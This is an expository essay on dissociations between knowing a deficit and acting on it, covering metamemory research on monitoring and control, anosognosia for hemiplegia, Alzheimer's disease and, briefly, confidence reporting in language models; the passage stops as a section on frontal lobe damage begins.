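# Knowing a Deficit and Acting on It: Dissociations in Patients and Language Models

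## Monitoring, control and what counts as a dissociation

Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, means judging how well one remembers, understands or performs and adjusting what one does accordingly. Brain damage can impair the adjusting while sparing the judging, although the two usually work together so smoothly that they seem like one ability. In a card-sorting test where the examiner changes the rule without saying so, a patient with frontal lobe damage may say that she is reaching for the wrong pile and still put the card there.

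Language models sometimes behave in a way that looks similar. For example, a model answers a factual question and, when the user asks how sure it is, reports 30% confidence. The user then offers to let it withdraw the answer, on terms that make withdrawing the better bet at that confidence, but the model does not withdraw it.

Without names for the parts, it is hard to tell whether the patient and the model are similar in more than broad outline. The names most psychologists use come from memory research.

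### Two levels and two flows

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided mental processes into two levels. The object level carries out the task, such as learning a word list or searching memory for the name of a capital. The meta level contains a model of the object level and uses that model to direct it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or stop an activity. Nelson and Narens compared the arrangement to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking.

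Sending a command, like speaking into a handset, gives no information about the other end of the line. Control therefore needs monitoring to be useful, but the two are logically independent, and a system could have either one alone. Nelson and Narens drew both kinds of system. One sends commands and gets no feedback. The other, which they called "spylike", has information about a system but no power over it. The patient at the card table seems to have this spylike relation to her own sorting.

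Most of the evidence about monitoring comes from asking people what they think they know. Nelson and Narens compared introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer trusted the telescope to show the sky as it is, whereas an optician studies the telescope itself, including its distortions. Like the optician, they treated a report of confidence as behaviour to explain, which may leave things out or add things that are not there. The report still matters because people act on what introspection tells them, even when it is distorted.

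The framework pairs particular judgements with particular decisions, and a student makes all of them when preparing for and taking an examination. Before she starts studying, she judges how hard each item will be to learn (an ease-of-learning judgement) and plans her time and method of study accordingly. While she studies, she predicts whether she will remember an item in the examination (a judgement of learning) and moves on once she thinks she is likely enough to remember it. During the examination, she may be unable to recall an answer but sense that she knows it. This feeling of knowing determines whether she keeps searching her memory or gives up. If she does recall an answer, her confidence in it determines whether she writes it down.

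The pairings hold loosely. People spend longer on items they expect to be hard, and they search longer before giving up when their feeling of knowing is stronger. But the correlations between judgement and study time are far from perfect, and ease-of-learning judgements, judgements of learning and feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another. Monitoring apparently involves several abilities. Someone who is good at predicting what she will remember may be poor at sensing whether she is about to recall a name, so a result about one judgement and one decision may not apply to the others.

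### Sensitivity and calibration

A confidence judgement can be good in two ways. Suppose someone answers four questions and gets two right. She rates her confidence in the right answers at 90% and 60%, and in the wrong answers at 70% and 30%.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. One measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is calculated by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and finding the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating. Here that is true of three of the four pairs (in the other, the right answer is rated 60% and the wrong one 70%), so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Many psychologists use a related measure, the gamma correlation, which leaves out ties. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in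 the wrong order, divided by their total. For these four answers it is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5, and chance is 0.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. The four ratings average 62.5% and the success rate is 50%, so this person is overconfident by 12.5 points. With more data, one would group her answers by rating and check, for example, whether 70% of the answers she rated at 70% were right.

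A person can be well calibrated on average without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, or the other way round. Someone who rated all four answers at 50% would have perfect average calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, since ties count as half. Someone who rated the right answers at 91% and the wrong ones at 90% would be very overconfident but have an AUROC of 1. The second person's ratings are far more useful for deciding which answers to hold back, because a cut-off between 90% and 91% removes every error and no right answers. The first person can only volunteer everything or nothing. Calibration matters when somebody has to choose the cut-off. Anyone who took the second person's ratings at face value and volunteered every answer rated more likely right than wrong would volunteer all four.

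The same measures apply to language models, as Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, but a model's confidence can be measured in more than one way. An investigator can ask the model to state how sure it is, or look at the probabilities it assigns to its possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and treat a high probability on the answer as high confidence. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities tend to separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. In their worked example, GPT-3.5, now a historical model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and was overconfident throughout. A model may therefore have a usable signal that its written statements do not reflect, and a verdict on what it "knows" depends on which signal the investigator reads.

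### Answering first, then choosing what to volunteer

An ordinary test requires an answer to every question, so it cannot show whether people act on their doubts. To address this, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, gave the same test twice. Seventy-one students at the University of Haifa first answered 60 general-knowledge questions, guessing where they had to, and rated the chance that each answer was right. Some had to produce the answers from memory, and others picked from five options. They then took the test again, but this time they could leave blanks without penalty and had money at stake. Some won one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, while the others lost ten for a wrong answer.

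The forced round shows what a person would answer and how confident she is in it, and the free round shows whether she volunteers that answer or withholds it. Together, the two rounds separate three quantities that ordinary scores combine. Monitoring effectiveness is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, which is sensitivity as defined above. The response criterion is the level of confidence she requires before she volunteers an answer. Control sensitivity, or "coupling" for short, is how closely her decision to volunteer or withhold each answer follows her confidence in it.

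The best criterion depends on the stakes. If a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one loses *l* and a blank scores zero, then an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average. That is positive when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). With equal stakes the threshold is 0.5, and with a tenfold penalty it is 10/11, or about 0.91. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's criterion by finding the single cut-off that best separated the volunteered answers from the withheld ones. The estimates averaged 0.61 under equal stakes and 0.84 under the heavy penalty, so the students moved their criterion in the right direction, though not quite far enough. A single cut-off per person fitted 92% of the decisions, so a confidence threshold describes the students' behaviour fairly well.

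Students' decisions to volunteer an answer were very closely tied to their confidence in it. Among students who answered from memory, the gamma correlation between confidence and volunteering averaged 0.97, while the correlation between confidence and being right averaged 0.87. With multiple choice, the two figures were 0.93 and 0.68. The students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had no better way to judge whether they were right.

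Under equal stakes, participants answering from memory raised the accuracy of what they reported from 47% to 76% by being selective, but the share of all 60 questions that they got right fell from 47% to 38%. As the criterion for volunteering an answer rises, each further gain in accuracy requires withholding more correct answers. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a perfectly calibrated person whose answers spread evenly over eleven confidence levels from 0 to 100%, so that half of them are right. If she withholds everything below 50%, accuracy climbs from 50% to 75% and the share of questions answered correctly drops from 50% to 41%. If she raises the criterion to 90%, accuracy reaches 95%, but she answers only 17% of the questions correctly. On a test that scores only the accuracy of volunteered answers, she could therefore raise her score by withholding almost all of them.

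In a further experiment, with 30 students, Koriat and Goldsmith included questions chosen to mislead. Many people, for example, are confident that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The correlation between confidence and being right was only 0.26 on these deceptive questions, against 0.90 on standard ones. Yet the correlation between confidence and volunteering an answer was nearly as high on the deceptive questions (0.88) as on the standard ones (0.95). When students were free to leave blanks, accuracy rose from 28% to 75% on the standard questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones. At the stakes used, accuracy below 50% loses money.

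The deceptive questions were also harder, which might explain the difference. To check this, Koriat and Goldsmith assembled a comparison set of standard and very difficult questions with nearly the same forced score, 11%. On that set, accuracy rose to 63%. The difference therefore arose because the students acted on an unreliable sense of which answers were right, not because the questions were hard.

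This result is a reason for caution about inferring a failure of control from a bad outcome. A person who confidently volunteers one wrong answer after another may still have good control over her answers. Recent benchmarks for language models use the same two-step design for this reason.

### Does confidence drive the choice?

A strong correlation between confidence and choice does not show that one causes the other. Both might depend on something else, such as how well the person knows the material. To find out, one has to change the person's confidence without changing how well they know the material.

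Metcalfe and Finn (2008), in *Evidence That Judgments of Learning Are Causally Related to Study Choice*, separated judged memory from actual memory by varying the study schedule. People studied some items three times in a first round and once in a second, and other items once and then three times. They recalled both sets equally well, but gave higher judgements of learning to the items they had studied three times in the first round. Their choices of what to study again followed these mistaken judgements. In another experiment, people made their judgements after a delay, and both the illusion and the bias in their choices disappeared. People also rated word pairs that are deceptively hard to recall as highly as easier pairs, and chose accordingly. This is about as good as evidence for causation gets in this area, because choices followed judged memory when it differed from actual memory.

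Control also affects monitoring. Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson (2006) found evidence of influence in both directions, sometimes in the same situation. A learner who has just spent a long time on a word pair may take that effort as a sign that the pair is hard. Asking for a judgement can also change the process being judged. Ingendahl and Undorf (2026), in *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?*, note that a growing body of research contradicts psychologists' earlier assumption that it does not. In one experiment in *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, people who had to make these judgements about unrelated word pairs later remembered fewer of the pairs and also asked to restudy more of them, perhaps to compensate for the extra load. An investigator who asks about confidence and then offers a choice may therefore produce some of the coupling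 she set out to measure.

Acting on a judgement does not always help. Nelson and Leonesio (1988) told some people to study for accuracy and others to study for speed. The accuracy group spent up to ten seconds longer per item, with most of the extra time going to difficult items, but remembered very little more. Nelson and Leonesio called this the "labor-in-vain effect". They also told people to keep studying each item until they were certain to recall it. Nelson and Narens report that these people later recalled only 49% of the items.

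The two results have different explanations. The learners who stopped at 49% had misjudged their own learning. Nelson and Narens suspected that people who judge an item just after looking at it are relying on what is still in short-term memory, which will be gone by the time of the test. In the labour-in-vain case, the learners spotted the hard items and spent longer on them, but this did not work, perhaps because looking at a word pair for a few extra seconds does little to help people learn it.

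Learners can benefit from controlling their own study time. Nelson and Leonesio's comparison did not show that dividing the time differently would have produced better results. Tullis and Benjamin (2011), in *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning*, tested the value of control more directly. People who set their own pace through a word list later recognised more of it than people who could not, even when both groups had the same total time. De Jonge, Tabbers and colleagues, in *The efficacy of self-paced study in multitrial learning*, found that self-paced learners of Dutch–English vocabulary did better than learners on three of four fixed schedules of equal total length. They did as well as learners on the fourth, which showed each pair twelve times for two seconds at a time.

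Healthy people also decline to act on judgements they sincerely hold, because a choice has consequences that a judgement doesn't. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* points out that a learner may rate 40 of 60 items as poorly learned yet choose to restudy fewer than 40, because restudying takes effort or because she underestimates how much it would help. Some gap between monitoring and control is therefore normal, and a patient's or a model's failure to act should be compared with this healthy baseline rather than with perfection.

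### Four combinations

A person may or may not report a deficit, and may or may not act on it, which gives four cases. Someone with a failing memory can illustrate all four.

| | Behaviour adjusts to the deficit | Behaviour does not adjust |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports the deficit** | Knows and acts: says her memory is poor and keeps a diary | Knows and does not act: says her memory is poor, keeps no diary and misses appointments |
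| **Does not report it** | Acts without reporting: insists her memory is fine and writes everything down | Neither: insists her memory is fine, keeps no diary and misses appointments |

The rows sort people by explicit awareness, which is what they say about the deficit when asked. In the lower left cell, the diary is the only sign that the person has registered the deficit, and psychologists call this implicit awareness. The inference is fragile because a woman may have kept a diary since her schooldays, not to compensate for memory loss. Her diary is evidence of awareness only if she began it, or came to rely on it more, as her memory failed.

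The lower right cell is the least informative about control. Someone who does not register a deficit has nothing to act on, so her inaction may come from a failure of monitoring alone, as with the students who were sure about Sydney.

The upper right cell, where the patient and the model from the opening both seem to belong, is the easiest to fill by mistake. Suppose a model puts its chance of being right at 30% and answers anyway, on a test with no penalty for errors. By the formula above, the sensible criterion is zero, so the model ought to answer. The same goes for a person who has no way to leave a blank or does not realise that she may. A low criterion also differs from weak coupling. Someone who volunteers every answer in which she has at least 10% confidence, and none below that, is rash, but her decisions follow her confidence exactly. Changing the stakes can distinguish the two,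 because a person with intact coupling and a low criterion should still withhold her least confident answers first as the penalty for errors rises.

Coupling between confidence and withholding has to be measured item by item, because totals can also mislead. A person who expresses doubt about 30 of her 100 answers and withholds 30 can appear to have good control even if her withholding is unrelated to her doubt. In that case, about nine answers would be both doubted and withheld by chance. Measuring coupling also requires confidence to vary. If a person rates every answer at 90%, the degree of coupling is undefined, whatever she withholds.

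### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists say that two abilities dissociate when one is impaired and the other is spared, or at least less impaired. A single case of this kind does not prove that the abilities are separate, because the impaired one may just be harder, so that any damage, or even fatigue, would affect it first. The usual remedy is a double dissociation, in which a second patient or group has the opposite pattern. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both patterns, although psychologists dispute how much more a double dissociation proves.

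Drugs provide an example in people without brain damage. Nelson and Narens cite findings that marijuana makes people volunteer more wrong answers on recall tests without changing their rate of correct recall, while alcohol lowers correct recall without increasing wrong answers. Together, these findings form a double dissociation between how much people can remember and how willing they are to volunteer an answer. At Mount Everest, people volunteered fewer wrong answers and recalled just as many right ones. Altitude and marijuana thus change the willingness to answer in opposite directions, but they don't form a double dissociation because both leave recall intact.

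The deceptive questions already provide one half of a double dissociation between monitoring and control, because monitoring fails while decisions still follow confidence. The other half would be a person whose confidence separates right from wrong answers about as well as other people's, but whose decisions ignore it. Low confidence and reckless answering are not enough to show this. The confidence must be informative, the stakes must make withholding answers worthwhile, and the decisions must fail to follow confidence across many items.

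### Knowing the deficit and knowing the plan

"She knows and does not act" can mean two different things, depending on what she knows. A man with a paralysed left arm may know that the arm does not move, which is knowledge about himself and, in Nelson and Narens's terms, comes from monitoring. He may also know a general fact about trays, that someone with only one working arm should carry one with the hand under its middle. A man who denies his paralysis can explain this and then reach for the tray with both hands. The link between his knowledge and his action need not be broken, since he does not think the advice applies to him.

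A person or model can also state the right plan and fail to follow it when no deficit is in question. This is called the knowing-doing gap. For example, a patient recites the rule of a task but breaks it, or a model names the best move in a game but plays another. This knowledge is about the task, so it belongs to the object level and may not involve monitoring in the strict sense. The woman at the card table is a more borderline case, because she remarks on an error as she makes it. If she had only recited the current sorting rule, we could tell that she knew the rule, but not whether she had noticed herself breaking it.

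## Patients who deny paralysis or memory loss and still adjust to it

Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own neurological deficit, and hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, usually after a stroke. The man who can explain how to carry a tray one-handed, but reaches for it with both hands, has the symptoms of anosognosia for hemiplegia. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the term "anosognosia" in 1914 for patients with a paralysed left side. Others have since extended it to blindness, memory loss and, more loosely, impairments that researchers impose on language models.

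This man behaves consistently with his denial, but other patients who deny their paralysis just as firmly still put their good hand under the middle of the tray.

### What patients say and how clinicians score it

Patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia may say that they can lift the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, describe patients who try to move the arm, fail, and then either keep denying the paralysis or say that the arm just moved. Patients' answers can also change within minutes. A patient may admit that his left hand is hard to move and then say that he has no trouble with everyday tasks.

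Most clinicians diagnose the condition by interview. On Bisiach and colleagues' 1986 scale, a patient scores 0 if she mentions the paralysis in reply to a general question about her complaints, and 1 if she mentions it only when the examiner asks about the strength of her limbs. She scores 2 if she acknowledges it only after the examiner demonstrates it, and 3 if she never does. Berti and colleagues added a direct test in 1996. The examiner asks a patient who denies the paralysis to touch the examiner's hand with her left hand, then asks whether she did.

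These interviews can misclassify people. A patient who is aware of her paralysis may not mention it because she is in pain and thinks the pain is more important. A patient who has been asked the same questions several times may learn which answers the staff expect without believing them.

Estimates of how many patients with right-hemisphere damage have anosognosia for hemiplegia, the denial of paralysis on one side, range from 15% to 54.1%. Marcel and colleagues (2004), whose figures appear in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, found it in 12 of 42 patients, or 29%. The range depends partly on when patients are tested, because the condition is fairly common just after a stroke and often fades within weeks. Studies also use different cutoffs. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, a lesion study, counted only patients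 who scored at least 2 on the Bisiach scale. Others also count patients who score 1.5, who say that the arm moves badly but blame an old operation or worn joints.

Interviews are also less suitable for patients with left-hemisphere damage, which often impairs language. The systematic review *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* notes that the standard interviews all depend on language. The VATAm questionnaire uses drawings instead. Patients rate how much trouble they would have with eight two-handed tasks, such as clapping, and a caregiver rates them on the same tasks. The gap between the two ratings measures unawareness. In *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala (2018) gave the questionnaire to 73 stroke patients. Twenty-one of the 43 with right-hemisphere damage (49%) and 14 of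 the 30 with left-hemisphere damage (47%) were unaware to some degree.

The same patients also took the Errand Choice Test. They look at pairs of everyday tasks, such as combing their hair and folding a sheet of paper, and choose which would be easier in their current condition, without being asked to rate their own abilities. Among the 71 patients with usable results, 33 counted as unaware on the questionnaire but only 22 on the choice test. Fifteen patients overrated their abilities on the questionnaire but chose as aware patients do on the choice test, while four did the opposite.

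The patients who failed the choice test chose much as healthy volunteers did. On a scale from 0 to 405, where a higher score means choosing more of the one-handed tasks, they averaged 236 and the volunteers averaged 241. Aware patients averaged 387, close to the 389 of healthy volunteers who imagined they could not move one arm. So the unaware patients could apparently tell how hard each task is for someone with two working hands, but they were wrong about how many working hands they had.

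### What patients do with their hands

In *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010) compared what 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage said with what they did. The patients rated themselves on the VATAm and, instead of choosing between drawings, attempted physical tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. The researchers scored how each patient approached the tasks. Patients with anosognosia tended to begin as if both hands worked, but explicit and implicit awareness could dissociate, and feedback affected the two differently.

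How a patient attempts a two-handed task can show whether she is aware of her paralysis, because many of these tasks have a recognisable one-handed solution. Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues (2013) list several in *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*. Someone who knows that one hand is useless opens a bottle by gripping it between her legs, ties a knot with the string lying on a table, and claps by laying the paralysed hand open on the table and striking it with the other. Two paralysed patients without anosognosia used such solutions on all six tasks that allowed one. Two patients with anosognosia used none, and turned the bottle cap as if the other hand were holding the bottle. Some patients therefore show neither explicit nor implicit awareness of their paralysis.

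Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011) made the approach quantitative in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*. They asked 12 patients with anosognosia how many hands they would use to pick up each of five objects and hold it level. The objects were a long rod, an umbrella, a basin, a saucepan and a tea tray with six glasses on it. If a patient said two, the examiner demonstrated the two-handed grip and then asked the patient to pick the object up. The researchers recorded where the good hand landed, as a percentage of the object's length from its right-hand end. Someone who expects the left hand to take the other end grasps near 0%, while someone who expects to lift with one hand grasps near the centre, at 50%.

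All 12 patients said that they could use both hands, but five averaged more than 25%, the researchers' cut-off for implicit awareness. Two grasped every object at the extreme right. The other five moved towards the centre only for the rod or the umbrella, perhaps because the length of these objects drew their attention to the left.

The cut-off makes the five "implicitly aware" patients look more alike than they were. Four averaged between 25% and 29%, about halfway between the two grips. The fifth averaged 40%, close to the five aware comparison patients, who averaged 43% to 50%. He was the only patient in the anosognosic group with left-hemisphere damage. The aware patients had neglect, a tendency to ignore the left side of space, so neglect alone does not make people grasp an object at its right-hand end.

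It is also unclear how much a shifted grip reveals about what a patient knows. The anosognosic patients were on average 75 days past their strokes, so some may have learned a one-handed grip through practice, as people learn many movements they can't describe. The deficit would then have changed their behaviour without giving them any general knowledge that the arm was paralysed.

The same 12 patients tried five two-handed actions, such as tying a knot and dealing cards, and judged their ability before, during and after each attempt. They earned up to three points per action, with more points for admitting a problem earlier. Three patients, who scored 8, 9 and 14 out of 15, counted as having emergent awareness, meaning they recognised the deficit only when they had to act. That number is weak evidence of how common emergent awareness is, because the cut-off was the top quarter of the group's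 own scores. All 12 patients admitted some difficulty with at least one action, though three did so only after failing.

None of the three patients with emergent awareness was among the five who had shifted their grip. Two of the three had grasped every object at the extreme right. Across the group, scores on the two tasks correlated at −0.68, so the patients who adjusted their grip most tended to be the slowest to say they had a problem.

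Brain scans suggested that the two failures came from different damage. Patients without implicit awareness tended to have damage to the middle temporal cortex and to white matter in front of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Those without emergent awareness had more damage to the brain's surface, including the insula, a fold of cortex that contributes to body awareness. Moro and colleagues had only CT scans, which show white matter imprecisely, and they warn that comparisons among so few patients have low statistical power.

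In *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010) measured how quickly 14 paralysed patients, half of them with anosognosia, could complete sentences while holding back the obvious ending. Unlike the aware patients, those with anosognosia slowed down more on sentences related to the deficit than on other unpleasant ones, yet they denied that the sentences applied to them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually. The seventh had more damage to the cortex, which does not fit well with the grasping study, where patients without implicit awareness tended to have damage beneath the cortex.

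One patient is not enough to answer the question, and the two tests may not measure the same ability. A patient could hesitate over a sentence about paralysis and still reach for a tray as if she could use both hands. Her hesitation would suggest that the subject means something to her, but it would not be compensation, because it would not reduce the harm from her paralysis.

### Intellectual, emergent and anticipatory awareness

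Emergent awareness is the middle level of a three-level model from head injury rehabilitation. The lowest level, intellectual awareness, is general knowledge that one has a deficit. The highest, anticipatory awareness, is the ability to foresee that the deficit will cause a problem and prepare for it.

A woman with a paralysed arm may show intellectual awareness by saying that she has had a stroke and is in hospital for rehabilitation, yet still insist that she can carry a tray. With emergent awareness, she realises that she cannot carry the tray when she tries to lift it and the glasses begin to slide. With anticipatory awareness, she asks someone else to carry it. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the levels differ in when monitoring informs control. If she notices the problem only once the glasses are sliding, she can put the tray down but can no longer plan a better way to lift it.

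The model ranks the kinds of awareness that people can report, and implicit awareness does not fit neatly into that ranking. A patient who takes a tray by the middle has adjusted before anything went wrong, as someone with anticipatory awareness would, even though she has just said she will use both hands.

### Admitting the paralysis and acting as if able

One patient in the grasping study, PS, came close to the reverse pattern. In the interview he scored 1 out of a possible 23 for unawareness, so he seemed to know that he was paralysed. But he said he would use both hands for every object, and he grasped them on average only 9% of the way along. His answers about the particular objects were wrong too, so he did not simply know what to do and then do something else. His general knowledge about his arm did not affect his plans for the objects.

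Moro, Besharati and colleagues (2021), in *The Motor Unawareness Assessment (MUNA)*, looked for both patterns in a much larger sample. They developed a 40-item battery and gave it to 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Most of the items are questions, for example about moving the arm, managing everyday activities and what the patient expects to be able to do next week. Three items are tasks in which the patient has to lift a tray of glasses, open a book at a set page or put a glove on the left hand.

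The researchers analysed 100 of the patients, after excluding 29 with too many missing answers and two with delusions about their limbs. Standard interviews had classed 48 of the 100 as anosognosic. A principal component analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, put the questions about motor ability in one component and the three actions in another. The two components did not correlate. The analysis also found components for ownership of the limb, for agency and illusory movement, and for emotional reactions, but problems in these areas were about as common in aware patients as in anosognosic ones.

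The published counts can be combined into a table of the 100 patients.

| | Actions adjusted to the paralysis | Actions not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledges the paralysis and its effects** | 37 | 15 |
| **Does not acknowledge them** | 17 | 31 |

Seventeen of the 100 patients failed on the questions but not on the actions, and 15 showed the opposite pattern, which is a double dissociation. But the two measures gave the same result in the other 68 patients, compared with about 50 expected by chance, so the separation is far from complete.

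The 15 patients who acknowledged the paralysis but failed on the actions may also be a mixed group. On each action, a patient scored 2 for behaving as if both hands worked, and 1 for hesitating or for starting with both hands and immediately correcting herself. The cut-off for the three actions together was 0.75, so a single hesitation was enough to fail. A patient who started to lift a tray with both hands out of habit and stopped at once would also fail, despite good monitoring and control. Failure on the actions was also associated with personal neglect, which is inattention to one side of one's own body. Some of these patients may therefore have known about the paralysis when asked but lost track of the arm when reaching for the tray.

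Patients may also fail to act on a deficit because it doesn't concern them. Babinski coined the term anosodiaphoria for patients who acknowledge their paralysis but seem not to mind it. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (Andrade, Guieysse and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to patients who describe their deficits accurately, show little emotion about them and act inappropriately. Their behavior could be mistaken for a weak link between knowledge and action, because a patient who doesn't mind dropping a tray has little reason to prevent it.

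### Alzheimer's disease

Many people with Alzheimer's disease do not realise how poor their memory has become. In *Eliciting Implicit Awareness in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Tondelli, Benuzzi and colleagues (2022) note that some of them still adjust their behaviour to their reduced abilities. Patients can also react emotionally to failing a task, in their facial expressions and in the feelings they report, although they are poor at judging how they did. Martyr and colleagues found that patients took longer to name the colour of a printed word if it related to dementia, whatever their level of explicit awareness. But their caregivers, who did not have dementia, also slowed down on these words, so the slowing may reflect worry about the illness in general rather than knowledge of having it.

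Tondelli and colleagues repeated the colour-naming task in a brain scanner with 21 patients who had Alzheimer's disease or a milder impairment. The 16 patients with recorded reaction times averaged 913 milliseconds on dementia-related words, 900 on other negative words and 894 on neutral ones, but these differences were not statistically significant. The posterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to emotional words, was less active for dementia-related words than for other negative words in the unaware patients, and slightly more active in the aware ones. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that unaware patients register their condition implicitly.

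Study time is a better test of adjustment because deciding how long to study is a form of control. In *Evidence for intact memory monitoring in Alzheimer's disease*, Moulin and colleagues (2000) showed patients and healthy people of the same age words that were easy or hard to recall. Participants either judged how likely they were to recall each word or studied it until they felt ready to do so. The patients judged easy words more likely to be recalled and studied hard words for longer. Their judgements distinguished easy words from hard ones as well as the healthy group's did.

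Earlier researchers had compared patients' judgements with what the patients later recalled. Moulin and colleagues avoided this comparison because patients with Alzheimer's disease recall so little that their predictions can look bad even when they have a sound sense of which words are harder to remember. However, their result doesn't show whether patients know how bad their memory is. Someone who believes she will remember every word might still see, from her familiarity with the words, that some are harder to remember than others.

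In *The effects of repetition on allocation of study time*, Moulin and colleagues (2000) presented words once, twice or three times in a list. Healthy people spent less time on repeated words and judged that they had learned them better. The patients also spent less time on repeated words, but their judgements of learning did not change. Repetition can therefore affect patients' study time without affecting their judgements. The experiment on hard and easy words does not show that judgements guide patients' study time either, since difficulty could affect each independently.

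The patients may have spent less time on repeated words only because they read them more fluently and felt finished sooner, without otherwise keeping track of their learning. People with Alzheimer's disease benefit from repetition on implicit memory tests even when they cannot say how often a word appeared. Stopping sooner may not have helped the patients. If repetition did little for their recall, they were spending less time on words they would soon forget.

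Patients may also notice a failure and then lose what they learned from it. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) describes an experiment in which patients estimated their performance more accurately after a test than before it, but an hour later were as inaccurate as before the test. Lenzoni and colleagues argue that many patients monitor their performance fairly well, but that memory damage prevents them from updating their long-term knowledge of themselves, so they describe their abilities as they were before the illness. But the evidence for good monitoring is mixed. In some experiments, patients predicted their overall score well but were worse than healthy people at judging which individual answers were right.

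Andrade and colleagues locate the fault earlier, in error detection. They suggest that damage to the brain's error-monitoring system makes patients unaware of their deficits, though intact emotional responses may still help them adjust. Damage to emotional processing would instead leave patients able to name their deficits but not adapt to them. Their evidence so far bears mainly on error detection. They followed 51 people who had amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, but still performed normally on cognitive tests. In the 15 who developed the disease within five years, an electrical brain response linked to awareness of errors weakened, and awareness of cognitive difficulties declined. The brain response grew stronger in the other 36.

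### Four explanations and their predictions

No explanation of anosognosia covers every case. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, think several mechanisms probably work together. Still, the main proposed explanations make different predictions about a patient who denies a deficit and adjusts to it.

She may know some facts about her condition and not others. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe patients who acknowledge the paralysis but not what it prevents them from doing. One of the five patients who shifted their grip in the grasping study answered every interview question about his arm and leg correctly, but denied that he would have any difficulty with everyday activities. Calling his awareness "implicit" is therefore a little misleading. But if partial knowledge were the whole explanation, patients' words and actions should agree when the question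 is about exactly the action that follows. Patients in the grasping study were asked such a question about each object, and five still said they would use both hands and then gripped nearer the centre.

Motivated denial is the idea that patients keep a painful fact out of mind. Weinstein and Kahn, who developed it in the 1950s, interviewed relatives and friends and found that, even before falling ill, patients with anosognosia had tended to cope with problems by denying them. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* lists motivated denial among the main hypotheses. The hypothesis predicts that patients register the deficit at some level and react to reminders of it, as most did in the sentence task. It also suggests that they should deny other serious problems, but four of the 12 patients in the grasping study were fully aware of their non-motor deficits. One would also expect distress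 to strengthen the denial, but when Besharati and colleagues (2014) induced negative emotion in anosognosic patients, the patients became more aware of their paralysis.

A traditional objection to motivated denial is that people with left-hemisphere damage have just as much reason to deny their paralysis but do so less often. The VATAm results weaken that objection because, on that measure, unawareness was about equally common after damage to either side.

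Another explanation is that a "comparator" in the brain fails. When someone decides to move, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like, and the comparator checks this prediction against sensory feedback. Without this check, a patient may mistake a movement she intended for one that happened. If so, she should still form intentions to move the paralysed arm. Garbarini and colleagues found signs of such intentions when they asked patients to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one. The lines became oval, as they do when both hands really move.

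The comparator account also predicts that false reports of movement depend on what the patient intends. Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this in 2008 by hiding each patient's paralysed arm and putting a lifelike rubber hand in its place. Sometimes the patient tried to raise her own hand, and sometimes she expected an examiner to lift it. Patients with anosognosia were usually right about whether the rubber hand had moved, but when they had tried to move their own hand, they often said the rubber hand had moved when it hadn't. *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, a review of such experiments, likewise traces the false experience of movement to a faulty check on whether an action went as predicted.

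A broken comparator does not explain why trying to act makes some patients more aware, or why a patient would shift her grip. Moro and colleagues suggest that confronting an obvious failure may partly restore the comparison, although they do not know how. They think the comparator may still work in patients who shift their grip. If so, something else must be keeping its results out of what these patients say.

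A failure to update self-knowledge would explain why an admission does not last. The patient would recognise a failure when it happens but later describe herself as if it had not, which fits the loss of accuracy after an hour in Alzheimer's disease. She could still adjust her grip if she can learn the movement through practice without changing what she believes about herself. Retesting the same patients after a delay would help to distinguish this problem from a broken comparator. If updating is the problem, patients who admit that they cannot lift the tray with both hands should deny it again an hour later but keep any one-handed grip they have learned. If the comparator is at fault, they should have trouble recognising the failure in the first place.

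## Frontal lobe damage: stating the right plan and not following it

Unlike patients who deny their paralysis, some patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, seem to get little wrong when an examiner questions them. They can describe a sensible way to do a task and score well on intelligence tests, yet they cannot hold down a job or run a household. Neuropsychologists call this the frontal lobe paradox, or the knowing-doing dissociation.

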